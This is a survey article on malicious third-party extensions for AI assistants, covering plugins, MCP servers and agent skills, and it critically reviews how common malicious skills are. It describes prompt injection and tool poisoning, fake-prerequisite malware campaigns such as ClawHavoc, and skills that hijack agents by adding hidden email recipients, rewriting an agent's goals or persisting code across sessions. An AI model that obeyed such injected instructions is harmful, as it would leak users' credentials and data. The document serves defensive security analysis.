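# Malicious plugins and third-party extensions for AI assistants: attack classes, evidence and defences

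## How AI assistants are extended and what an extension can reach

Third-party extensions let outside developers add tools, data, code or instructions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A travel company can add a flight search, for example, and a programmer can add a page of advice on testing software. The language model inside an assistant only produces text, so it needs another program, called the host, to use tools. The host loads extensions, shows the model what they offer, and carries out the actions the model chooses. Hosts include ChatGPT, Claude Desktop, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

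An extension may be a web service on its developer's server, a program on the user's laptop, or a plain text file. Its technical form largely determines how much a dishonest author can reach.

### From ChatGPT plugins to agent skills

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. The launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, listed twelve outside developers, including Expedia, Slack and the travel search site KAYAK. A plugin was a web service, described by two files, that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store that June. According to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026), OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024 and shut the plugins down on April 9.

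Custom GPTs replaced ChatGPT plugins. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, reference files and selected capabilities. Builders could set one up without programming and list it in OpenAI's GPT Store. It connects to outside web services through Actions, which are structured much like the old plugins. Gizmodo quoted some developers who thought plugins were the better product.

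OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs, with an extension to February 2027 for some government and business customers. Personal accounts can no longer create new ones. The retirement applies to every ChatGPT plan, although the detailed dates in OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* are for Enterprise customers, and the FAQ allows for exceptions on other plans. Builders can move a GPT's instructions into one of OpenAI's newer plugins, but they have to rebuild its Actions separately, as the competing vendor Pickaxe notes.

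Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) solved a more general problem. Until then, each connection between an assistant and a data source needed its own custom code. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a single open standard instead. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and any host that follows the standard can use it. Despite the name, an MCP server can run on the user's own computer. In the first working version, the Claude Desktop app started the servers as processes and exchanged messages with them (Willison, 2024, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Support for remote servers followed. Tens of thousands of servers appeared in less than a year, according to *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The protocol has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, on whose site *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados,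 2026) gives July 28, 2026 as the date of the latest version.

Agent skills are the simplest form of extension. A skill is a folder that an agent loads when a task calls for it. It contains a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts. Anthropic brought skills to Claude Code in October 2025 and published the format as an open specification, which OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line agent also support. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that community catalogues had indexed more than 98,000 skills within three months of their launch. Attackers have used another catalogue, the open registry ClawHub, to spread malware.

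Meanwhile, OpenAI went back to the word "plugin". According to the software vendor Alpic, ChatGPT gained a directory of apps built on MCP in December 2025, and a separate set of plugins for Codex grew from March 2026. In July 2026 the app directory became the Plugin Directory. OpenAI's developer page *Plugins* describes a plugin as a bundle of skills, MCP servers and optional interfaces. The bundle adds little technology of its own, so most of what applies to MCP servers and skills also applies to today's plugins.

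### The life of a request

KAYAK's 2023 plugin is a good example because its files are short and public. The first file, the manifest, contains the plugin's name, its login method, a link to the second file and two descriptions of what the plugin does. The language model receives `description_for_model`, and people browsing the store see `description_for_human`. In the simplified manifest that Iqbal and colleagues print, the two differ only by a full stop. Both describe searching for flights, stays and rental cars, or recommending places that fit a budget.

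The plugin format did not require the description shown to users to match the one given to the model, so an author could tell the model something different from what users saw. The two differ harmlessly in OpenAI's own example, a to-do list manager, where users see "Manages your TODOs!" and the model receives a drier sentence about an app for managing a user's to-dos.

The second file, the API specification, lists the requests that KAYAK's server accepts. It gives each request a short summary in English and a list of the data it needs. The flight search, for instance, has an origin field, which the file says "will be approximated if not specified".

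Suppose a user wants to fly from Boston to Lisbon in May. The request then runs as follows:

1. The user installs the KAYAK plugin from the store.
2. ChatGPT copies the model's description and the list of possible requests into the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes anything. From then on they sit beside the user's own words.
3. The user asks for a flight. The model compares the question with the descriptions in its context, picks KAYAK's flight search and fills in the parameters, such as the origin and the dates.
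4. ChatGPT, as the host, sends the request to KAYAK's server, and the server runs the search. The request may include details that the user did not type, such as a country and state.
5. KAYAK's answer returns to the context. The model reads it and writes a reply for the user.

Two features of this sequence matter for security. First, the model chooses a tool by reading a prose description, so the wording influences what happens next, including which company gets the user's business. Second, apart from a few moments such as logging in, the user doesn't interact with the plugin directly and sees only the model's account of what KAYAK returned.

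MCP follows the same sequence under different names. The host connects to each server and loads the names and descriptions of that server's tools into the model's context. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model, as Wang and colleagues describe. The practical difference is scale, since users routinely connect several servers at once and all the tool descriptions enter the same context.

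A skill mainly adds instructions to the context. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-level scheme in which the host loads only as much as the task needs. It loads a short description first, then the full text of SKILL.md if the skill looks relevant, and then the scripts and other files. The agent typically runs any script with the same command-line access it uses for its ordinary work.

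How much of this the user gets to approve depends on the host. The MCP specification directs hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But the Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so they depend on whoever builds the host. ChatGPT may ask for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, depending on the type of action and how the builder configured the GPT.

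### Where the code runs, and with whose privileges

A program's privileges are what the computer allows it to do, such as reading certain files, opening network connections or starting other programs. An extension that runs on its developer's server has no privileges on the user's machine. It receives the parameters that the host sends and has access to any account the user has linked to it. OpenAI limited its 2023 plugins further by restricting each one to communication with its own web domain and by giving it user identifiers that lasted no more than a day. However, OpenAI states that it does not audit or control how outside services use or store the data that a GPT sends them.

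An extension that runs on the user's machine can have much more access. The host launches a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server as a separate process, and the MCP project's security documentation warns that the two may run with equivalent privileges. The project does not count attacks between them as vulnerabilities, reasoning that someone who installs a local server has already trusted it. On an ordinary laptop without further restrictions, such a server can read whatever the user can read, including source code and saved access keys.

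Installing a skill also typically grants it the user's full local privileges, with little scrutiny or confirmation, according to Liu and colleagues. They contrast this with MCP, whose code they describe as running on separately administered servers. That is true only of remote servers. A local MCP server can reach about as much as a skill's script can.

| Form | Where its code runs | With whose privileges | What the user sees |
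|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin (2023–24) | Developer's server | None on the user's machine; access to linked accounts | The description for people, and the model's reply |
| Custom GPT with an Action | Developer's server | The same | The GPT's public description, and sometimes a request for approval |
| Remote MCP server | Operator's server | The same | Whatever the host shows, often a tool name and a request for approval |
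| Local MCP server | User's machine | Often the user's own | The same as for a remote server |
| Agent skill | User's machine, if it has scripts | Usually the user's own | Every file, for a user who opens the folder; otherwise little |
| Plugin in ChatGPT or Codex (2026) | Outside servers, the user's machine, or both | Linked accounts for remote apps; often the user's own for local ones | A description and a list of skills and apps before installation |

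Today's plugins, in the last row, can include local MCP apps that run on the user's computer through the ChatGPT desktop app, as well as apps that connect to a remote service with the permissions of the user's account there. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* advises users to review a plugin's included apps and setup requirements before installing it. Once a plugin is installed, ChatGPT uses it automatically whenever it seems relevant. So what users install as a "plugin" may be a page of instructions, a web service or a program with access to their files.

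### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if its user or operator had written it. It works because the user's question, the host's rules, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach the model as one body of text. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but no hard barrier separates instructions from information. Suppose a hotel search returns guest reviews, and one review contains an instruction to forward the user's latest emails. The model may treat the instruction as part of its task and, if it has an email tool, forward the emails.

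Researchers call this the indirect form, because the attacker never types anything into the conversation. In the hotel example, the extension is legitimate and only passes on a stranger's words. The attack is easier with a malicious extension, because its author also writes the tool descriptions and can put the instruction there, a variant known as tool poisoning. Before the 2023 launch, testers working with OpenAI found ways that plugins released without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions.

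### Software supply-chain attacks

A software supply-chain attack does harm through a component that the victim installs from someone else. The attacker can publish something that looks useful, or take over something people already use, and wait for victims to install it, without having to break into their computers. Programmers knew about this problem long before AI assistants existed, because modern software consists largely of other people's packages. Thousands of browser extensions have secretly collected their users' data. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 74.8% of the malicious packages on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, reached end users.

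Extensions for AI assistants inherit all of this. Liu and colleagues see two differences in the case of skills. First, a skill already has the user's privileges when it starts, so its author doesn't need to find and exploit a flaw. This seems to me a difference of degree, since a malicious Python package often has the same advantage. The second difference is more fundamental, because a skill can carry its attack in ordinary sentences, which a catalogue's code checks are not designed to examine.

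### Code and words

An extension can do harm through its code or its text. The code can steal files or open a connection to an attacker, as any malicious program can, without needing to deceive the model. Text in a description, an instruction file or a returned result can lead the model to misuse tools that the host has already given it. Liu and colleagues also distinguish between code-level and instruction-level attacks.

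Where an extension's code runs limits only the first channel. A remote server cannot open a file on the user's laptop, but it can return text that gets a coding agent to open the file and send the contents back as a parameter of the next request. A skill with no scripts can do the same through SKILL.md. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog describes an agent with unrestrained command-line access as "one injected instruction away" from leaking data, whether that access came from an extension or from the host itself. The project treats risk as a property of the whole session because users combine tools from several servers. A weather service that is harmless alone can become a risk in a session that also has access to a user's email.

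## What counts as a malicious extension and how common they are

Published rates of malicious extensions range from under 1% to nearly half, largely because some counts include careless code, false alarms, and legitimate extensions that expose their users to attacks by others. Almost all of these rates are for agent skills, which researchers can download by the tens of thousands from open catalogues.

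### Malicious, vulnerable and suspicious

An extension is *malicious* if someone built or altered it to harm the person who installs it. The harm may be stolen passwords, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, or an assistant that works against its user. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues classify a skill as malicious only if it shows at least one of six behaviours, such as collecting credentials without permission or running code from an outside source. Its code or wording must also point to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. The definition has to include intent because plenty of legitimate software downloads and runs code from elsewhere.

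A *vulnerable* extension unintentionally exposes its user to attack by someone else. For example, a skill may print an access key into the conversation or read forum posts that could contain prompt injection. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the security company Snyk, describes a skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill directed agents to fetch new instructions from the site every few hours, so whoever controlled the site could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users.

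*Suspicious* means only that a scanner has flagged the extension. A closer look may show that it is malicious, vulnerable or harmless.

An app that helps its own user do harm is a separate problem. A custom GPT that writes phishing emails on request breaks OpenAI's rules, but its user gets what they asked for and the victims are other people. Warning users about dangerous extensions doesn't prevent this harm.

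### Hard cases

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weak points. Skills for this work have to search for passwords and list sensitive files, as skills built to steal data also do. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted a sample of skills by purpose. Their scanner flagged 60 of the 89 security-testing skills, but after reading those 60, they judged that 41 behaved like legitimate tools. The other 19 showed signs of a real problem, such as hidden data transfers or a misleading description.

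Whether a skill is malicious in the sense used here depends on whose secrets it collects and who receives them. A skill that shows the tester what it found on the target is not malicious, even if the tester is a criminal attacking a stranger, but it is malicious if it also copies the tester's own passwords to its author. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) describes a toolset that had genuine features for simulating attacks but could also send out credentials and gain lasting, highly privileged access, well beyond what it advertised.

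A credential manager reads passwords by design and may copy them to a server. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a skill, found on a public marketplace, that posed as a secure credential backup and uploaded the user's private-key files. The code of the two can look almost identical, so a reviewer has to find out where the secrets go and whether the user agreed to send them there. A legitimate credential manager may still be vulnerable, for instance if it prints a password into the conversation.

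A dormant trigger is a condition that must hold before part of the code runs. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection, Stealth Ops, downloaded a further program only if it had administrator rights, was on a live company server and was running outside office hours. Such a skill is malicious from the day its author publishes it, even if the conditions are never met. But a condition alone is weak evidence of malice, since a legitimate deployment tool may also behave differently on a live server. The reviewer has to work out what the code would do once triggered. If that depends on a file the author hasn't yet put online, nobody can tell in advance, and the skill counts only as suspicious.

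Even experts who can read a skill's full text often disagree about whether it is malicious. In Etteib and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently read 359 skills that their detector had flagged. They settled on 131 malicious skills, 80 offensive or dual-use tools and 27 false alarms, and the remaining 121 stayed in dispute. Of the 131, 49 were openly malicious, with words like "stealer" in the title, and the researchers suspect that people had uploaded skills of this kind for testing. The other 82 were disguised as something useful. Because a third of the cases were unresolved, stricter or more lenient reviewers could have produced a very different count.

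### What the large percentages measure

The often-quoted figure of 26.1% comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, whose first author, Yi Liu, also led *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In December 2025, Liu's team collected 42,447 skills from two open catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After removing duplicates, very short files, skills not in English and skills whose source had disappeared, they analysed the remaining 31,132. Their scanner, which combined fixed search patterns with a language model's judgement, found at least one "vulnerability" in 8,126 of them. The team uses that word for deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because the scanner cannot reliably distinguish between them.

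In about half of the 26.1% (12.8% of all skills), the scanner found only low-severity patterns, such as relying on an outside package without fixing its version. Another 8.1% of all skills were ambiguous, and the remaining 5.2% had high-severity patterns. The study says these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but its manual check supports a weaker reading. Of the 87 highest-risk skills, 23 showed clear signs of malice, and the others could have been careless or malicious. Those 23 make up less than 0.1% of the collection, although the study does not report manually checking the rest of the 1,619 high-severity skills.

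Snyk's audit is a clearer case of the terms getting mixed up. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned every skill ClawHub had hosted up to early February 2026, and the 100 most used skills on a second catalogue, Skills.sh. The scanner reported at least one critical issue (prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) in 534 of the 3,984 skills (13.4%). Reviewers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious, but did not have time to check everything the scanner had flagged.

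A much larger group of 1,467 skills had a security flaw of some kind, including non-malicious skills that read public web pages. Snyk's (2026) headline called these "1467 Malicious Payloads" and put prompt injection at 36%. The article itself gives 76 confirmed payloads, and Snyk's detector had reported prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The research paper *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) repeats the mistake, citing Snyk as having documented 1,467 malicious payloads.

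The highest rates come from the scanners that catalogues run themselves. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tool. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it checked, while a scanner from Cisco flagged 16.7%. The tools also tend to flag different skills. Five tools examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and 8,402 of these were flagged by at least one tool. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one tool and 33 by all five.

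Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms came from reading skills in isolation. A skill that reads cloud access keys may look like it is stealing them when viewed on its own, but look ordinary inside a project for managing cloud servers. They drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated high-risk, and compared each skill with the code and documentation in its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

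The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. The test also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository to compare them with, so it does not show how much of the 46.8% was false alarms. An attacker can also write an innocent-looking repository around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign, but a sample of 18 could easily miss a problem that affects one repository in ten. Repository context probably clears most flags on GitHub-hosted skills, but it is unknown how many of the cleared skills are real attacks.

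### The study that confirmed 157 malicious skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues scanned skills and then ran the suspicious ones to see what they did. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index public code repositories without vetting them. They searched every SKILL.md file and script for 14 patterns, such as code that gathers access keys or downloads and runs a script. They also used a language model to check the text for manipulative instructions. This first pass flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

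The researchers then ran each of these skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from real files and accounts. They planted fake access keys inside and recorded network connections, file access and requests to the operating system. They ran each skill three to five times with varied inputs, some written by a language model to suit the skill's description, under a limit of 60 seconds. They looked for skills that sent the fake keys out, contacted undocumented addresses, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly used administrator rights, and found that 762 skills did at least one of these things.

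Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 skills, comparing the logs and code with the documentation. They confirmed a skill only if both rated it at least probably malicious. That left 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the 605 rejected skills were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as penetration-testing utilities and credential managers. The catalogues' maintainers later removed all 157 confirmed skills, which gives the classification some outside support.

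The paper describes two types of attacker. *Data Thieves*, who account for 110 of the 157 skills, have the skill download and run an outside script, usually to steal credentials. *Agent Hijackers*, with 16 skills, override the agent's instructions to control its behaviour. One email skill contained instructions to add the attacker as a hidden recipient on messages with several addressees, without asking or telling the user. Eight skills combined both methods, and the remaining 23 used neither.

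One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, but all followed one template and shared 26 identical lines. The template included a promise never to transmit the user's credentials, but it had the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

This concentration weakens the evidence for two distinct types. At least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves must be copies of that one template, so the statistical tests that separate the types count dozens of copies from one publisher as independent cases. Agent Hijackers clearly exist, but 16 examples are weak evidence of how common they are among attackers in general. Without the dominant publisher, the study would have confirmed 72 malicious skills, or 0.07% of the collection.

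The team recorded 632 separate findings in the 157 skills, about four per skill. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in scripts. The team concludes that scanners need to understand natural language as well as code, which seems right. But a SKILL.md file can also contain ordinary commands for the agent to run, so a finding there is not necessarily an attempt to persuade the model. Only 209 of all the findings fell into the team's categories for attacks through instructions, so at least 323 of the findings in SKILL.md files were of other kinds, such as commands to download and run a script. A scanner that reads only script files would miss these too.

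### Dormant triggers and the 0.16% figure

The sandbox could confirm only what a skill did within a minute. To find out what it had missed, the researchers read a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that had been flagged but not confirmed. They classed 93.2% as containing dormant triggers that the sandbox had not set off, 4.9% as legitimate security tools, and 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session.

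If every skill with a dormant trigger were malicious, the sample would imply about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the rate would rise from 0.16% to about 4%. The paper's appendix calls these skills "dormant malware", which is close to this reading, but it also calls them potential threats.

There are reasons to doubt it. The three groups add up to 100%, which leaves no room for ordinary harmless software, even though the search patterns match things as common as sending data to a website. The sample should also have included about 60 of the 605 skills that triggered an indicator but were not confirmed as malicious. Reviewers had already judged most of those 605 to be benign tools, yet only about 20 of the 413 skills were placed in the legitimate group. The researchers probably counted much ordinary conditional code as dormant triggers.

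The 1.9% is easier to interpret. Scaled up, it adds about 78 malicious skills and raises the rate to 0.24%. That rate still excludes any attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and never reached the sandbox.

MalSkills, a detector that Wang and colleagues built, offers a partial cross-check. It analyses a skill's text and code to trace where sensitive data would go, without running the skill, so detection doesn't depend on triggering the malicious behaviour. The collection they scanned included about 20,700 entries from the same two catalogues, skills.rest and SkillsMP. MalSkills flagged 170 of these (0.8%), and the team confirmed 93 (0.45%) as malicious. Some malicious skills had probably disappeared from the catalogues by then, and MalSkills misses some too. Still, if 4% of the skills in these catalogues had been malicious, a detector of this kind should have flagged far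 more.

The 0.16% figure is therefore best read as a minimum. When Wang and colleagues tested the earlier study's published pipeline on 100 known malicious skills, it caught only nine, which also suggests an undercount. For these two catalogues in early 2026, a true rate of several tenths of a percent seems more plausible than 0.16% or 4%.

### Later counts

MalSkills examined 150,108 skills from seven catalogues and flagged 620. Two authors reviewed each flagged skill, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious and reported them to the catalogues. Many of the other 220 were harmless skills with risky-looking steps, such as downloading an installer and running it at once. Reviewers often cannot judge such a step without examining the downloaded program. ClawHub accounted for about a quarter of the skills examined and 230 of the 400 confirmed cases. Nine in ten confirmed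 cases across all catalogues involved data theft.

ESET's (2026) threat report for the first half of the year covered far more skills. Of about 900,000 analysed between March and May, ESET considered 25,000 suspicious and over 3,000 malicious. According to Palmer, the malicious total was roughly 600 at the start of the reporting period. Neither account gives the number of skills at that point, so the increase may partly reflect growth in the collection. ESET's category also seems broader than the definition used here, because it covers skills that may serve their own users well. Its examples include skills that use hacking tools such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers, and Palmer notes that some toolsets are openly offered to attackers.

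OpenClaw is a personal AI agent whose skills come from ClawHub. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published by the malware-checking service VirusTotal, describes hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills that the service detected within a few days around the start of February. The detections coincided with ClawHavoc, a large malware campaign on ClawHub. The article's opening doesn't give a total number of skills, so the count shows the scale of the attack but not the proportion of skills that were malicious.

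| Source | Skills examined | What the count includes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's listings | Flagged by the catalogue's scanners | Not given | 46.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 data | 31,132 | Any risky pattern, including careless code | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Critical issue reported by a scanner | 534 | 13.4% |
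| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Suspicious | 25,000 | 2.8% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Malicious, in a broad sense | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | Confirmed malicious | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 data | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Confirmed malicious | 131 | 0.10% |

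Snyk's 1.9% stands out among the confirmed counts because its researchers worked from a historical copy of ClawHub, which included skills the registry had already taken down. When they published, only 8 of the 76 malicious skills, or 0.2% of all skills examined, were still available to install. Etteib and colleagues' figure is low because they set their detector to raise very few false alarms. At that setting, it caught only about half of the planted attacks in the laboratory.

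These shares don't measure the chance that a particular user has installed a malicious skill. Snyk told its readers that any skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but that follows only if people pick skills at random. Snyk's scan found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, so someone who sticks to popular skills there probably faces a much lower risk. Popularity is an imperfect guide, though, because attackers can inflate download counts, and Snyk's researchers saw many malicious skills reach significant download numbers before they were removed.

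## Malware delivered through extensions

Most of the skills that researchers have confirmed as malicious deliver ordinary malware that steals passwords or gives an attacker control of the computer. The malware would do the same damage if it arrived as an email attachment. The assistant may run it, but the attack doesn't depend on manipulating the assistant into acting against its user.

### Running during a task

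This problem is familiar from package catalogues such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A malicious package usually runs as soon as someone installs it or a program loads it, whereas a skill's code runs later, while the agent is working on a user's task. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this delay helps the attacker, because a harmful step can pass for progress on the task. Reading a saved password can look like logging in, and starting an unknown program can look like setting up a helper.

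The security company Koi (2026) found two malicious skills that searched Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Most of their code appeared to serve that purpose, but one extra line in the search function contacted the attacker's server and ran whatever code it returned. At the time, the returned code opened a connection that let the attacker type commands on the user's machine. The attack began only when the user asked for a search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

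The difference between skills and packages is less clear-cut than it sounds. Package authors can also hide code in a function that runs only when a program calls it. In the most common attack on skill users, the malware arrives during set-up, before the skill does any work. The attacker writes in the skill's instructions that it first needs another program, which is the malware. Guo and colleagues call this a fake prerequisite.

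### ClawHavoc

The largest known campaign of this kind hit OpenClaw's skill registry, ClawHub, in early 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill, a Polymarket trading bot, to January 27. A few more followed over the next two days. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. Koi made the campaign public the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

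The attackers gave their skills names that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social-media tools, 34 Polymarket bots and 28 automatic updaters. Another 29 used misspelt or slightly altered versions of ClawHub's own name, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped it. These numbers are approximate, because Koi's categories add up to slightly more than the 335 skills it attributes to the campaign. Many of the skills were near-duplicates, including 22 cryptocurrency "insider wallet finders", most of which differ in name only by a random ending.

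Some of the skills used the names of well-known companies, including 17 that claimed to connect to Google Workspace. Brand impersonation is also a common lure in other catalogues. In Liu and colleagues' study, the most prolific publisher imitated brands including Spotify, DocuSign, LinkedIn and Apple Music. An attacker can impersonate a brand without an existing skill to copy. Someone who wants an agent to handle DocuSign contracts will search for that name, and in an open registry it may be hard to tell whether DocuSign had anything to do with the result. The brand also makes a login request look normal, since a real DocuSign skill would need access to the user's account.

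The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation. Antiy describes files of 500 to 700 lines, which it suspects the attackers wrote with AI. Under "Prerequisites" or "Setup", the attackers told users to install a helper program. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run its contents, while Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal.

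This arrangement kept the malware out of the skill itself. ClawHub stored mainly a text file with a link, and the password stopped antivirus software from looking inside the archive. The extra installation step also did not seem strange to people who run their own AI agents, because they are used to installing additional components before anything works. Antiy adds that technically skilled people can be easier to catch with this trick, because a beginner might not manage to open a command window.

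On a Mac, the supposed helper was Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, access keys and similar secrets and sends them to the attacker. Criminals can rent AMOS on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It first shows a fake prompt for the user's system password, then gathers saved browser logins, the Mac's stored passwords, Telegram conversations, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version was a trojan that could also record what the user typed.

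ClawHub's maintainers removed most of the skills by hand. Antiy quotes a February 3 notice about the removals, but two days later Antiy could still download 60 malicious packages from one account. Together, those packages had been downloaded 14,285 times. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because a download did no harm until the user or their agent also installed the prerequisite, and automated downloads may have inflated it.

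### Why the counts differ

Reports on ClawHub give the number of malicious skills as 341, more than 800 or 1,184. All three figures date from February 2026.

| Date | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Koi | 341 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub |
| February 5 | Antiy | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones |
| February 16 | Koi | 824 | Koi's total after ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

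The figure of 341, which The Hacker News (2026) and others repeated, is about 12% of the skills Koi audited. It is slightly too high for ClawHavoc, because Koi attributed only 335 of the skills to that campaign, based on their nearly identical methods. The other six were the two Polymarket skills with a hidden backdoor, three that asked users to install a fake login tool, and a weather skill that sent OpenClaw's configuration file, which can contain access keys, to an outside address.

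Koi's second count is higher at least partly because the attacks had grown. By February 16, the attackers had spread to about 25 new categories, including skills that claimed to scan other skills for malware. Koi describes 824 as the new total of its findings, so the figure probably includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Dividing it by the 10,700 skills then on the registry would therefore give a misleading rate.

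Antiy's number is higher than Koi's even though it is eleven days older, so the registry's growth cannot explain the difference. Antiy searched ClawHub's whole history and used the name ClawHavoc for everything malicious it found, including the weather skill and one of the Polymarket backdoors. That may not explain the whole difference, because Snyk's scan of a historical copy of ClawHub reported critical issues of any kind in only 534 skills. Antiy may have counted several versions or repeat uploads of the same skill as separate packages. Snyk's copy may also have been less complete.

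The safest figure for the size of the campaign when it became public is 335, because Koi published the name of every skill. The figure of 1,184 may be closer to a count of uploads. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks carried malicious payloads. That is the same order of magnitude as Koi's 12%, and both figures describe a short period when a few accounts were flooding a small registry.

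### What 703 real samples show

For MalSkillBench, a benchmark for testing scanners, Guo and colleagues collected 703 skills that real attackers had published from 50 accounts on ClawHub. Two researchers reviewed the code and text of each one. The fake prerequisite appeared in 607 of them (86.3%), and the main harmful behaviour of 609 was installing malware. Most of the others also used familiar attacks, such as stealing credentials (33 skills) or copying files to an outside address (18).

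Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, or 81%. They are probably the top two accounts on Antiy's list, which together published 90% of Antiy's 1,184 packages. Only 247 skills (35%) targeted cryptocurrency users, so the paper's abstract overstates how uniform the targets were when it describes the collection as dominated by one cryptocurrency-theft campaign. A single account published 78% of those 247 skills.

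Part of the concentration comes from how the researchers collected their samples. Many malicious skills had already disappeared from ClawHub, so they started with the names and accounts in public reports. They then looked for other skills by the same accounts or on similar topics, and recovered deleted ones from the change history of the repositories that had held them. One blog post about a prolific account can therefore add hundreds of skills to the sample. The method would probably miss an attacker who published a single unusual skill and whom nobody had written about.

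The 86.3% therefore measures how common the fake prerequisite was among uploads, and is much weaker evidence of how many attackers chose it. Without the two large accounts, 134 skills from 48 accounts remain, and at least 38 of those skills (28%) used the method. That minimum assumes that all 569 skills from the large accounts used a fake prerequisite. If some used another method, the share among the smaller accounts is higher. The 50 accounts may also belong to far fewer than 50 people, since Antiy did not work out how the accounts it found were related.

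Because of this concentration, closing two accounts early would have prevented most of the uploads, and a filter for one template would have caught many of them. But the same filter might not catch anything in the next campaign. A scanner can also score well on these 703 skills by recognising just one family of malware, which is why Guo and colleagues added thousands of artificial samples to their benchmark.

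Twelve skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself. Some rewrote its goals or identity, and others tried to override its instructions. One, disguised as an autonomous agent, had a script that changed the purpose stated in the agent's prompt to serving the attacker's project and spreading it to other agents. Another skill, project-init, changed Claude Code's settings so that every new session would download and run code from the attacker, even if the user never opened the skill again. Conventional malware has long done something similar by adding itself to the list of programs that start with the computer.

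### TrojanPony

ClawHavoc depended on someone following a suspicious instruction. A later campaign, which the security company AIR Security named TrojanPony, removed that step by putting the malware inside copies of popular coding skills. AIR published its findings on November 26, 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes them in detail.

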